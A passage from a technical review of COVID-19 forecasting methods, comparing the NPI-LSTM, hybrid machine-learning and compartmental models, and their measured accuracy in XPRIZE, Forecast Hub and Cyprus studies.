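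The NPI-LSTM's training does not enforce such a condition. In *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2025) derive a related stability condition for LSTMs that model thermal systems, and note that a trained network may be unstable even if the process it models is stable. The Valencia experiments are good evidence that the standard predictor had one limit per policy for realistic starting points, but a network trained on other data could behave differently. The Valencia team's own predictor has nine versions of h for different groups of places, so each version can have its own limit under the same policy.

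### How immunity stops growth in a rollout

When the predicted ratio has settled above 1, the correction for immunity determines when the epidemic peaks. The case average changes each day by a factor of R × (1 − y/P), so growth stops when recorded cases reach a share of the population equal to

y/P = 1 − 1/R

At a ratio of 1.03, daily cases stop growing once 2.9 percent of the population has been recorded as cases. The country in the earlier example is already at 2 percent, so its cases grow by 0.9 percent a day instead of 3 percent. If the network keeps predicting 1.03, cases peak after about ten weeks at roughly 1,400 a day.

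In a compartmental model with the same initial growth, the number of infectious people keeps growing until a much larger share of the population has been infected. In an SIR model (which has no exposed compartment) with a transmission rate of 0.23 and a recovery rate of 0.2 a day, this number initially grows by a factor of 1 + 0.23 − 0.2 = 1.03 a day. Growth stops when 0.23 × S/P equals 0.2, which happens when 13 percent of the population has been infected, four and a half times the NPI-LSTM's threshold.

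The two models differ because the NPI-LSTM's correction reduces the whole ratio, even though immunity reduces only new infections. The correction would be exact only if every infection lasted one day.

Under-reporting has the opposite effect because the correction uses recorded cases rather than infections. The last column of the table shows what share of the population has a recorded case when growth in the SIR model stops, assuming health authorities detect one in four infections.

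| Initial daily ratio | NPI-LSTM: recorded cases when growth stops | SIR: infections when growth stops | SIR: recorded cases when growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 2.9% | 13.0% | 3.3% |
| 1.10 | 9.1% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| 1.20 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 12.5% |

At this detection rate, the two errors nearly cancel by luck. At a ratio of 1.03, growth should stop when 13 percent of people have been infected. If authorities detect one infection in 20, growth continues in the forecast until 58 percent have been infected. If they detect 60 percent of infections, it stops at about 5 percent. Better testing can therefore move the forecast peak from much too late to much too early, even if the network predicts the initial ratio perfectly.

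Miikkulainen and colleagues suggested adding a factor for people who have lost their immunity, whom the formula leaves out.

Even a faulty correction limits compounding errors when the forecast is too high. Suppose cases in a country of 10 million stay at 1,000 a day, and the network wrongly predicts a ratio of 1.02 every day. Without the correction, the forecast would reach about 35,000 cases a day after 180 days. With it, and assuming no earlier cases, growth stops after about three months at around 3,000 a day. Zehtabian and colleagues similarly concluded that compartmental equations can help prevent runaway errors, although they found that an SIR model alone could not predict accurately. The correction doesn't help when the forecast is too low. If the network wrongly predicts a ratio of 0.98 every day, the forecast still falls to about 26 cases a day after 180 days.

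### Uncertainty from sampled rollouts

A single rollout produces one curve with no estimate of its error. To add a range, Miikkulainen's team extended RIO, the error model that produces its one-day ranges. *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2019) introduced RIO, which leaves the trained network unchanged and learns from its residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted ratios in the training data.

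RIO uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the residual for a new input from the residuals of similar past inputs. Two inputs count as similar if they produce similar internal states in the two LSTMs and similar predicted ratios. If the network's predictions were about 0.02 too low in most similar cases, RIO raises the new prediction by roughly that amount. It outputs a normal distribution for the next day's ratio instead of a single value, and the distribution is wider when there are few similar cases.

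To forecast many days ahead, the program draws a random ratio from the predicted distribution for each day and feeds it back into the network to predict the next. The team ran this process 100 times and, for each future day, shaded the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecasts. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, about half of all outcomes would fall outside this band.

The bands stayed narrow under strict policies and often became much wider under lenient ones. The team attributed this to the training data, which included few examples of countries lifting most of their restrictions. This is a strength of the method, since RIO's wider bands can show that a policy is unlike those in the training data. The bands were also often lopsided, extending further toward higher case numbers than lower ones.

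The forecast's main omission is error that persists from one day to the next. Each step draws a new error independently of the earlier ones, as if the network might underestimate one day and overestimate the next under the same policy. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect of this choice in a simulated system where each value is the previous one multiplied by an uncertain factor. Over 20,000 runs, outcomes spread much more widely when the factor was unknown but constant than when the program drew a new one at every step, although the single-step uncertainty was the same.

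A rollout multiplies the case count by a predicted ratio each day, so errors in the ratio compound. A 2 percent error typically grows to about 30 percent after 180 days if its direction is random each day, but to a factor of 35 if its direction is constant. RIO's rollouts fall between these two cases, because a randomly high ratio also raises the predictions that follow it. But none of them accounts for the possibility that the network is wrong about a lockdown's effect and stays wrong for six months.

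In *The Past Does Matter* (2022), Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart found the same incorrect assumption of independence in earlier work on forecasting with Gaussian processes. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes a remedy, in which the program adds each randomly drawn value to the Gaussian process's data so that later draws in the same rollout are consistent with it. A rollout that begins with an underestimate under some policy then tends to keep underestimating under that policy. The computation grows with the cube of the forecast's length, as Hewing and colleagues note, but 180 daily steps would still be manageable.

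This would leave out some sources of uncertainty. RIO learns from the network's residuals on one-day predictions with true inputs, so its training data include none of the errors the network makes when it runs on its own output. All 100 rollouts also use the same correction for immunity and assume that the government follows the schedule exactly.

Miikkulainen and colleagues report how often the true value fell within the predicted range for one-day predictions, but not for the bands around their 180-day forecasts. They left the band out of a retrospective forecast for Britain starting in March 2020 because the uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

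## Can the two approaches be combined?

Hybrid models use machine learning to predict the transmission rate β from policy, then use compartmental equations to calculate the resulting cases. A compartmental model alone needs future transmission rates as an input to forecast cases. A learned model can predict growth from a policy schedule, but the NPI-LSTM corrects only roughly for immunity.

Suppose a government plans to close workplaces, and the learned part predicts that the transmission rate β will fall from 0.30 to 0.18 a day. If people stay infectious for five days, R_t falls from 1.5 to 0.9, ignoring immunity. The compartmental equations then determine when cases start to fall and how quickly. The main difficulty is in training, because nobody records β, so every hybrid needs a way to learn it from other data.

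### Fitting the rate between policy changes

Janko and colleagues estimated β separately for each phase of an epidemic, using an SEIRD model, which is an SEIR model with an added compartment for deaths. They started a new interval in each territory's record whenever at least two NPIs changed on the same day or the weekly average of infections switched between rising and falling. For each interval, they fitted constant values of β, σ (the rate at which exposed people become infectious) and μ (the death rate) to reported infections and deaths.

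The team then trained three regression models, one per rate, to predict these fitted values. Their inputs were the twelve XPRIZE indicators, how long each NPI had been in force, past infections, virus variants and vaccination. The team compared ten kinds of model, including several based on decision trees. The most accurate was ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Because it adds up a separate effect for each NPI, it can't represent interactions between NPIs, which were a main reason for using a neural network.

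The team knew of no strong reason why NPIs should affect σ or μ, but predicting β alone gave worse results. This is probably because errors in the three fitted rates offset one another, so a fitted β is only right when used with the σ and μ from the same interval.

The team compared the models using cross-validation by territory. It divided the territories into ten groups, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. This prevented models from doing well by interpolating between neighbouring weeks of the same territory, which a random split would allow. But the method doesn't separate past from future, so a model tested on Austria in November 2020 could have been trained on data from Germany from the same month or later.

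The regression greatly overestimated the effect of public information campaigns, which almost never changed. This does little harm while the campaigns continue, but β would change by an implausible amount if a schedule dropped them. The team corrected the coefficient by hand, using a study by Haug and colleagues that estimated the effects of information campaigns and four other NPIs, including school closing and cancelling public events. For each of the four, the team took the ratio of the information campaigns' effect to that NPI's effect in the study, applied it to its own coefficient for that NPI, and averaged the four results. It then reran the regression with the relative sizes of the NPI effects fixed.

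### From the regression to a forecast

The program rescales the predicted rates so that the forecast starts from the values most recently fitted for that territory. For example, if the regression predicts a β of 0.30 under current policy and 0.24 once schools close, but the last fitted value is 0.20, the program multiplies both predictions by 0.20/0.30. β then starts at 0.20 and falls to 0.16. The regression therefore supplies only the relative change, a 20 percent drop, while the level comes from the territory's recent data.

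If the predicted rates imply a reproduction number above 5, the program lowers β until the number is 5. The team added this cap because an unusual input could produce such high values, which don't occur in real data. The program also smooths the daily rates and chooses the initial number of exposed people so that the forecast matches reported infections on the first day.

The team tested the model on fifty 70-day periods in each of 194 territories, for a total of 9,700 tests. On day 70, its average error was 5.9 times lower than that of the XPRIZE competition's standard predictor, a version of the NPI-LSTM.

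Two simpler versions of the hybrid help explain this result. One used the regression's rates without rescaling, and the other ignored policy and kept the last fitted rates for all 70 days. The version that ignored policy did better on average. The full hybrid beat both, but Janko and colleagues write that the benefit of machine learning "does not appear to be huge", except when NPIs change a lot, when it is significant. Most of the hybrid's advantage over the standard predictor therefore seems to come from the SEIRD equations and the recently fitted rates rather than from what the regression learned about policy.

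The competition tested an earlier version of the model more strictly, on cases that had not yet occurred. That version ranked between first and fourth over two months in 235 territories. The team still recommends using the model mainly for 30 to 45 days ahead and updating the forecast as data arrive. Predictions are least reliable when infections are growing quickly, because small errors in the rates compound and because people voluntarily become more cautious, which the NPI record doesn't show.

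### Recovering a rate for every day

*A hypothesis-free bridging of disease dynamics and non-pharmaceutical policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calculates β for each day instead of each interval. Its compartmental model separates infectious people with symptoms from those without. The model assumes that 70 percent of infections cause no symptoms, and that people spend an average of 14 days exposed and 14 days infectious.

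Like the Irish method, their "inverse method" solves the equations backwards. It treats the day's reported cases as the exposed people who develop symptoms that day. A fourteenth of exposed people leave the exposed compartment each day, and 30 percent of those develop symptoms, so 30,000 reported cases imply 1.4 million exposed people. If there are 30,600 cases the next day, the number of exposed people must have risen to 1,428,000. Since 100,000 people also left the compartment, 128,000 must have caught the virus. β is this number divided by the number of infectious people, with lower weights for exposed and asymptomatic people, and by the susceptible share of the population.

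Running the equations forward with these values reproduces the reported cases almost perfectly. This is not evidence of accuracy, because the method chooses each day's β to produce this match. The method is also very sensitive to noise. If reports fell from 30,000 to 27,000, the number of exposed people would have to fall by 140,000, although only 100,000 left that group, so β would be negative. Any one-day fall of more than about 7 percent makes β negative, and ordinary weekend dips can be larger. Wang and colleagues nonetheless consider it an advantage that users don't have to smooth the case counts first.

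The recovered β also depends on the assumed durations. The assumed incubation period of 14 days is at the top of the official range of 2 to 14 days, and more than twice the five to six days that Sruthi and colleagues used. Undetected infections add another error. As *Robust Inverse Reconstruction of Time-Varying Transmission Rates Across Model Structures* points out, a disease may already be spreading fast while reported cases are still few.

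Wang and colleagues used a gradient boosting model, the same kind as XGBoost, to predict β. Its inputs were 13 Oxford indicators for the United States, calculated as population-weighted averages across the states. They trained it on data from 4 April 2020 up to a cut-off date, predicted daily cases for the next 35 days, and repeated this for 18 cut-off dates a week apart.

The error averaged 27 percent of actual cases, but it was 70 percent for the first test period, from mid-July to late August, and 5 percent for one that began three weeks later. For the seven periods that began in October or November, it was between 23 and 38 percent. The 18 periods overlap so much that together they cover only 154 days, enough for little more than four non-overlapping tests.

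Three features of the test make the 27 percent hard to interpret. The model received the policies that governments later adopted. The team chose the boosting settings that gave the lowest average error over these same test periods, so the periods were not unseen. It also didn't compare the forecasts with a simpler method, such as keeping the latest β, which proved hard to beat in Ljubljana. The study therefore doesn't show how much the learned part improved on the equations alone.

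Wang and colleagues compared different inputs and found an average error of 36 percent with mobility data in place of policy, and 26 percent with mobility plus testing, tracing and mask policies. *A novel hybrid supervised and unsupervised hierarchical ensemble* reports that a later study by Wang's group, which included the vaccination period, reached an error of about 15 percent using mobility data. A real forecast could not use such inputs directly, because future mobility is unknown.

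### When a good rate gives bad case numbers

The Ljubljana and inverse-method models both learn to match β rather than the case numbers that the equations produce from it. Accurate predictions of transmission can still lead to inaccurate case numbers, as happened with the Austrian model in *Neural Network Augmented Compartmental Pandemic Models*. Its neural network accounted for 93 percent of the variation in Austria's estimated reproduction number on validation data. When a compartmental model used these predictions to simulate the epidemic, the peaks came at about the right times, but the numbers of infections and deaths were wrong by orders of magnitude.

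The researchers then trained further networks to correct the output. The corrected curves closely followed the recorded epidemic from March 2020 to March 2021, but the correction undermines the reason for using a hybrid, because the final case numbers no longer have to satisfy the compartmental equations and a correction learned from one year's policies may not work for a different policy schedule.

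### Training through the equations

Arık, Li and colleagues at Google Cloud (2020) avoided this mismatch in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* by training the whole model at once. Their program runs the equations, compares the resulting deaths, cases and hospital numbers with the data, and works backwards to adjust whatever determined the rates, so it never needs a separate estimate of β to learn from.

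The equations are fixed, though they include extra compartments for undetected infections and hospital patients. The learned part is a set of "encoders", one for each rate at which people move between compartments. An encoder calculates

rate = upper limit × sigmoid(constants + weighted sum of inputs)

The inputs include mobility, policy and population density. The upper limit for β is 1. If the expression in brackets is −1.4, β is 0.20, and if a ban on gatherings lowers the expression to −1.7, β falls to 0.15. Because the sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, β cannot be negative, whereas it can be in Wilk and colleagues' additive formula. Training penalises reproduction numbers above 5. All locations share the same weights, but each has its own constant. A penalty keeps these constants small so that the model relies on the inputs.

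The team tested versions of the model with parts removed. The table shows the average error in 14-day forecasts of deaths in US states for three forecast dates in 2020.

| Version | 25 May | 1 June | 8 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SEIR without encoders | 87.3 | 76.1 | 71.0 |
| Standard SEIR with encoders | 50.0 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Extra compartments without encoders | 69.2 | 36.8 | 28.7 |
| Extra compartments with encoders | 32.9 | 23.8 | 26.5 |

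The encoders roughly halved the error of the standard SEIR model but helped the extended model much less on the last date. Mixing true past values with the model's own predictions during training mattered far more. Without this mixing, the errors were between 793 and 1,904. It is one of the remedies for the gap between training and rollout that the NPI-LSTM lacked.

*A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* (Arık, Shor and colleagues, 2021) evaluates 28-day forecasts that the team published every day for eight weeks, ending in January 2021. For the United States, the error was 7 percent for new deaths and 19 percent for new cases. For Japan, it was 29 and 27 percent. The model's average error for cumulative US deaths was lower than that of 32 of the 33 models in the comparison, significantly so for 13. For cases, the model was not significantly better or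 worse than any of them.

In this study, learning the rates from inputs instead of keeping them constant reduced the error for deaths by only 1.6 percent (± 2.9 percentage points), while the mixed training reduced it by 35 percent. Many of the people who will die in the next four weeks are already infected, so a change in policy has little time to affect the total. The small gain from inputs therefore doesn't prove that policy has little effect on transmission.

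### Borrowing from other countries

Another weakness is that the NPI-LSTM predicts the same proportional effect for a policy in every country. *When and How to Lift the Lockdown?* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) presents a model in which the effect depends on 35 features of the country, such as median age, population density and health spending. The model can, for example, use Sweden's experience to estimate what would have happened in Norway under looser rules.

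The model consists of two Gaussian processes, the kind of statistical model that RIO uses. The upper one learns from data on 170 countries how features and nine policy indicators determine β and the other SEIR parameters. It keeps β between zero and twice a reference value from early data in Wuhan. The SEIR equations then turn these parameters into a curve of expected deaths. The lower process starts from this curve but can depart from it as a country's own data accumulate, so only the initial expectation has to follow the equations.

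The team tested forecasts of cumulative US deaths 14 days ahead from three dates in spring 2020. A plain SEIR model was wrong by about 4,800, 24,200 and 21,300 deaths. The hybrid was wrong by about 1,400, 4,500 and 600, while a version trained only on US data was wrong by about 4,400, 8,300 and 900. Data from other countries therefore improved the 14-day forecasts, although the US-only version did better in one of the three 7-day tests. The team didn't test a version without the policy indicators, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from them.

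### Neural networks as terms in the equations

Dandekar and Barbastathis (2020), in *Neural Network aided quarantine control model estimation of global Covid-19 spread*, left β constant and added a new term to the SIR equations. In their model, infectious people leave the infectious compartment at the usual recovery rate γ plus a quarantine rate Q(t), so that early in the epidemic

R_t = β / (γ + Q(t))

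A small neural network calculates the quarantine rate, Q, from the numbers of susceptible, infectious, recovered and quarantined people. The rest of the equations keep their usual form, but the program also estimates β and γ from the data. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, raising Q from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers R_t from 2.5 to 0.83.

Plain SIR and SEIR models with constant rates could not reproduce the plateau in Wuhan's infections. With the added term, the model matched it. When the team trained the model on data up to 3 March 2020, it also predicted the following three weeks well, although the plateau had already begun by 3 March. For the United States, the model predicted that if policy stayed the same, the spread would halt by 20 April 2020, with about 600,000 people infected. Few states had loosened restrictions by that date, but the country was still recording more than 20,000 new cases a day.

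The network receives no policy data, so the model can't calculate Q under a new policy schedule. The team noted only that Q rose at about the time governments tightened their rules. For its scenarios, the team gradually replaced the American Q with the one learned from Wuhan, Italy or South Korea. This shows what would happen if US transmission came to resemble Italy's, but not which NPIs would achieve that.

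SL-BiLEM, a model in Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, combines policy with the voluntary caution that the Ljubljana model left out. It multiplies a baseline β by three factors, for policy, news coverage and people's response to risk. The policy factor is

1 − ρ × s

where s is the strictness of policy from 0 to 1, and ρ is the largest reduction that policy can achieve, 0.5 by default. A small neural network learns the response to risk from case data. Its weights can't be negative, so people in the model never become less careful when infections rise or rules tighten. Further constraints prevent sudden jumps in their behaviour.

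The researchers tested forecasts on three small outbreaks: COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess cruise ship, influenza in a British boarding school and COVID-19 in an Illinois school district. SL-BiLEM was the most accurate of eight models on the first two. In Illinois, an SEIR model in which transmission drops once cases pass a threshold did slightly better than SL-BiLEM, with an error of 6.9 compared with 7.1, so a simple rule about behaviour can work as well as a learned one.

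In another test, the training data contained only mild restrictions (s no higher than 0.3), and the models then had to forecast under a strict lockdown (s of 0.9). Compared with their ordinary forecasts, error rose by 53 percent for SL-BiLEM, 120 percent for an SEIR model with a simple policy step, and 1,142 percent for a purely data-driven neural network.

This result favours building policy into the equations, but SL-BiLEM's advantage depends partly on assumptions about the lockdown. The straight-line policy formula and the value of ρ largely determine the modelled effect of strict rules. The researchers considered values of ρ from 0.2 to 0.8. Under mild restrictions, with s at 0.3, the two ends of that range leave 94 and 76 percent of transmission, a fairly small difference, so the right value is hard to identify from data from that period. Under the lockdown, they leave 82 and 28 percent.

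### What the equations can't supply

A hybrid still needs future policy as an input. The Ljubljana model takes a planned policy schedule, so its forecasts are conditional on that schedule. Arık and colleagues' model instead predicts each changing input from its past values, unless a user replaces the prediction. In their later study, replacing the predicted NPIs with the ones actually adopted improved the forecasts on all but one of the test dates. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* reports that some successful forecasters projected transmission by assuming that current NPIs would continue, and others by assuming that the reproduction number would return to 1.

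The link from policy to β also has to remain stable. If a new variant raises transmission by half, the Ljubljana team can account for it by refitting β once cases have risen, but a forecast made before then will be too low. Even after refitting, the forecast assumes that closing schools has the same relative effect as before. Janko and colleagues expected that their model would need adjusting for later variants. Their regression also gave stay-at-home orders a small coefficient, probably because governments usually issued them alongside many other NPIs. Adding compartmental equations doesn't separate the effects of measures introduced together.

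Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* that many straightforward combinations fail when the data capture only part of the epidemic and transmission keeps changing. They instead split the recorded infections into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and use these to guide the changing rates. This can help a model follow a shift that has begun to appear in the data, but a government considering a policy it has never tried has no such data yet.

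## How accurate are learned and compartmental forecasts?

Forecast errors are hard to compare across studies because they depend on what a model predicts, how far ahead, and for which months. The errors also depend on whether the model is given the policies that governments later adopted. If it isn't, some of the error comes from not knowing what governments would do.

### The NPI-LSTM on 20 countries

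Miikkulainen and colleagues trained the NPI-LSTM on data up to 6 May 2020 and forecast the next 14 days for the 20 countries with the most cases. They compared it with four standard methods: linear regression, a random forest, support vector regression (SVR), which predicts from a new example's similarity to past ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network without memory. They trained each of the five models ten times to predict the daily case ratio.

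The main measure, the normalised case error, is based on total cases over the fortnight. For each country, the team divided the difference between the predicted and actual totals by the actual total, then averaged the results across countries. If a country has 10,000 cases and the forecast is 14,200 or 5,800, its error is 0.42. Because the measure doesn't account for timing, a forecast that is too high in the first week and too low by the same number of cases in the second has an error of 0.

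| Method | Normalised case error | Error in cases, all countries | Average rank (0 is best, 4 is worst) | One-day error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPI-LSTM | 0.42 | 154,194 | 1.46 | 0.510 |
| Linear regression | 0.64 | 176,070 | 1.63 | 0.902 |
| SVR | 0.71 | 280,731 | 1.76 | 0.520 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 221,308 | 1.98 | 0.512 |
| MLP | 2.47 | 1,089,126 | 3.19 | 0.769 |

The NPI-LSTM did best on every measure. Compared with linear regression, its normalised error was about a third lower, but its error in case numbers was only 12 percent lower. Countries with large epidemics dominate the error in case numbers, so the network's advantage was mostly in countries with fewer cases. Its average rank was 1.46, which means another method often did better in individual countries.

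A few extreme days probably account for most of the one-day error of 0.51. Ratios are usually close to 1, so if errors were typically that large, a forecast would be useless within days. Much smaller daily errors are enough to produce the 42 percent error in the 14-day total. For example, if cases are flat and every predicted ratio is 4.6 percent too high, the total is 42 percent too high. The team capped ratios at 2 in the training data but did not describe a cap for the test data, where a correction to a country's records could produce a much larger ratio. The NPI-LSTM, the random forest and SVR also have nearly identical one-day errors, as one would expect if all three missed the same unpredictable days.

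Extreme days can also explain why the random forest and SVR beat linear regression one day ahead but lost to it over 14 days. In the one-day test, each method receives the true ratios of the previous 21 days. Linear regression's predictions change in proportion to its inputs, so one huge ratio can spoil them for up to three weeks. The other two methods are protected from such days because a random forest averages training outcomes, none of which exceeds 2, and SVR tends towards a constant when its inputs are unlike the training data.

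This protection matters less in the 14-day forecast because the methods receive their own predictions as input instead of the true ratios for those days. A small, persistent bias then adds more error than an occasional large miss. A constant bias of about 8.5 percent a day would produce the random forest's error of 0.95. Miikkulainen and colleagues say only that standard nonlinear methods have difficulty forecasting beyond a single day.

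For 17 selected countries, the team reported a one-day error of 0.034, compared with 0.51 here. Extreme days may also explain much of this gap, because the team removed days with a ratio above 2 from the 17-country test. Neither figure is strong evidence of how accurate a longer forecast would be.

The test did not include a compartmental model or a simple rule such as repeating the last week's average. It is therefore evidence that the NPI-LSTM's design improves on standard machine learning, but not on compartmental models. It also covers only 14 days early in the pandemic, and the team did not state which NPI levels the methods received for that period.

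### Live scoring in the XPRIZE competition

The first phase of the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge was a stricter test because the outcomes did not yet exist when teams submitted their models. XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020) set a deadline of 22 December 2020, after which teams could not change their models and the models had no internet access. The organisers ran the models repeatedly and compared their forecasts with new case counts until 12 January 2021. They planned to keep running the finalists' models until late February to test them over a longer period.

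Each model had to cover every region in the competition and be able to forecast up to 180 days ahead in less than an hour. The organisers supplied the past and current NPIs from the Oxford record, updated as governments changed their policies. They did not supply new case counts, so a model that needed recent cases had to use its own predictions. The competition therefore tested forecasts conditional on the actual policy.

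For each region, the organisers added up each model's daily errors in predicting the seven-day average of cases per 100,000 people. If a model predicts averages of 21, 25 and 22 on three days and the true values are 20, 22 and 24, its error is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. They ranked the models within each region and then averaged each model's ranks over all regions. Averaging ranks gave Luxembourg as much weight as India. The ranks show only how models did relative to each other, so a highly ranked forecast may still have been too inaccurate to use. Judges also considered qualities such as innovation when choosing up to 50 teams for the second phase, on recommending policies.

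Both eventual winners, the Ljubljana and Valencia teams, did well in this phase. Lozano and colleagues report that their Valencia predictor had the third-best average rank. Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge* publishes the leaderboards without the teams' names.

The Valencia team also compared its predictor with the competition's standard predictor, a version of the NPI-LSTM, in 236 countries and regions. The team trained all the models on data from the 20 most affected countries, from 11 March to 17 December 2020.

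| Predictor | Error per 100,000, three weeks | Average rank | Error per 100,000, 180 days | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPRIZE standard predictor | 157.92 | 2.11 | 935.34 | 2.30 |
| Valencia without cluster models | 138.21 | 2.14 | 825.38 | 1.83 |
| Valencia with cluster models | 126.33 | 1.75 | 803.59 | 1.87 |

The full Valencia predictor's error was 20 percent lower than the standard predictor's at three weeks and 14 percent lower at 180 days. The separate models for groups of similar places helped mainly in the short forecasts. At 180 days, they lowered the error by less than 3 percent and made the average rank slightly worse.

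Ranks run from 1 to 3. At three weeks, the version without cluster models had a 12 percent lower error than the standard predictor but a slightly worse rank. It must have been much more accurate in some regions and slightly less accurate in many others.

If the team added up daily errors as the competition did, 126.33 over three weeks is an error of about 6 cases per 100,000 people a day, and 803.59 over 180 days is about 4.5. The longer forecasts weren't necessarily better, since errors tend to be smaller when there are fewer cases, and Lozano and colleagues don't give the dates of the test periods or the number of cases in them. They describe the predictor as very accurate during Spain's third wave, when the Valencian government used it, but give no figures for that. The predictor was compared only with another LSTM, so the results don't show how a compartmental model would have done.

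### Accuracy over several months

Zehtabian and colleagues, whose team ranked fifth of 336 registered teams on 14 January 2021, tested 11 months later whether the kinds of model that had done well over three weeks would also do well over several months. Nobody expected models trained in 2020 to remain accurate, so they retrained each design for two longer tests. In the first, they trained the models on data from January to July 2020 and predicted August to December. In the second, they trained them on all of 2020 and predicted January to April 2021.

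The team compared four designs. Two were the NPI-LSTM and the team's own simpler LSTM. The other two, an LSTM and a transformer, added Hofstede's cultural scores and the shares of people who are susceptible, infected and recovered in an SIR model. A transformer processes all 21 days at once instead of one after another. All four designs received the NPIs that governments actually adopted in the test months.

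The transformer had the lowest error, but the team concluded that using a transformer was not decisive and that medium-term accuracy was "still very low". On the team's world map of errors, the best category covers regions with a total error of up to 2,000 cases per 100,000 people from August to December (an average of about 13 a day), and the worst covers those with 8,000 or more (about 52 or more a day).

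The models were given the government policies, so these errors came from mispredicting how the epidemic would develop under those policies, not from wrong guesses about what governments would do. The study didn't compare the models with a simple baseline, such as assuming that cases would stay at their latest level, so it can't show whether they did better than one. The paper's remark that humanity's ability to predict the spread was "little better than random" is an overall judgement, not a result of these tests.

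### Learned and mechanistic models over four weeks

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst created in April 2020, has the largest collection of COVID-19 forecasts. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. A similar hub collected forecasts for Europe.

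Teams submitted forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths every week. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* describes death forecasts for one to four weeks ahead, each giving 23 points of a probability distribution, from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The hub combined the submissions into an ensemble. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, the ensemble in that period took the median of all the models at each of these points. If three models put the 90th percentile at 900, 1,000 and 1,400 deaths, the ensemble put it at 1,000, so one extreme model had little influence.

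The hub let teams use any information and did not give them a common policy schedule, so one team could assume that restrictions would continue while another assumed they would end. A hub score therefore depends on both the model and its team's policy assumptions, whereas XPRIZE gave every entrant the same policies.

Several evaluations of the hub use its forecasts of deaths, including *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) and *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022). Deaths are a convenient target for a learned model because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks have already tested positive. For the same reason, accurate forecasts of deaths are weak evidence that a model represents policy well.

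*Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Sundar, Schwab and colleagues, 2021) compared eight models on the hub by their forecasts of weekly deaths, nationally and by state, one to four weeks ahead, from November 2020 to April 2021. The two learned models were the team's own model, MIT-LCP, which uses gradient-boosted trees, and a regression model from the University of Michigan. The other six were mechanistic, including DELPHI and the University of Massachusetts's MechBayes, which fits compartmental equations with Bayesian statistics.

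The learned models did better at short horizons, when recent data were informative, and the mechanistic models did better further ahead. MIT-LCP's most useful inputs help explain this, because they included the number of cases two and three weeks earlier, which is roughly the time from infection to death. Those cases are already on record for a one-week forecast, but many of the infections relevant to a four-week forecast haven't happened yet, so a model has to estimate how many there will be.

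The mechanistic models varied widely in accuracy, though. Standard SEIR models typically did worse than the others, and many did worse than a baseline with no mechanism, while MechBayes did well. How a team estimated transmission therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it used compartmental equations. MIT-LCP's inputs included mobility but not policies, and Sundar and colleagues call the lack of policy data a major limitation of forecasting models. They suggest that teams could use a shared policy dataset to forecast under each policy a government might adopt.

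Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, tested how much a single piece of epidemiology can add to a statistical forecast. They multiplied each forecast value by

e^(−θ × total forecast so far)

where the total is the sum of all forecast values up to that day. The parameter θ sets how quickly an epidemic uses up its supply of susceptible people. Suppose a model predicts 100 hospital admissions every day and θ is 0.0001. By day 7 the total is 700, so the forecast falls to 93. By day 28 the total is 2,800, and the forecast falls to 76. The program chooses the θ that would have most improved its own past forecasts, so θ stays at zero until a first wave begins to slow.

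The team applied this adjustment to three standard methods for extending a recent trend, using US hospital admissions from October 2020 to September 2023. The average error fell by 8 to 13 percent, depending on the method, and by about 20 percent during the first Omicron wave. Nearly all of the improvement came at longer horizons. Four weeks ahead, the error fell by 11 to 15 percent, but one week ahead the change ranged from a 6 percent decrease to a 2 percent increase. The adjustment also improved the hub's ensemble by 5 percent overall and by 10 percent before and during peaks.

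The NPI-LSTM's correction for immunity has the same purpose, but its strength depends on how many infections a country detects. Gibson and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the strength from past forecasts. But past waves also slowed because people became careful and governments imposed restrictions, and θ may include some of those effects. This does no harm in an ordinary forecast, but a modeller who used the adjusted forecast to compare policies could count the effect of restrictions twice.

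### Simple baselines

Improving on an obvious guess is often a harder test for a model than beating another model. Two studies of Cyprus show how small the difference between a model and such a guess can be. *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) forecasts daily cases over the next seven days. It compares XGBoost and a transformer with simple rules and with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. None of the models received policy data. The table shows the average percentage error for three test periods.

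| Method | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last day | 32.0 | 32.0 | 39.3 |
| Repeat last week's average | 35.4 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| ARIMA | 31.2 | 27.6 | 30.9 |
| XGBoost, trained on Cyprus | 27.4 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| XGBoost, trained on all countries | 24.5 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| Transformer, trained on Cyprus | 32.4 | 28.7 | 30.5 |
| Transformer, trained on all countries | 24.1 | 19.6 | 21.4 |

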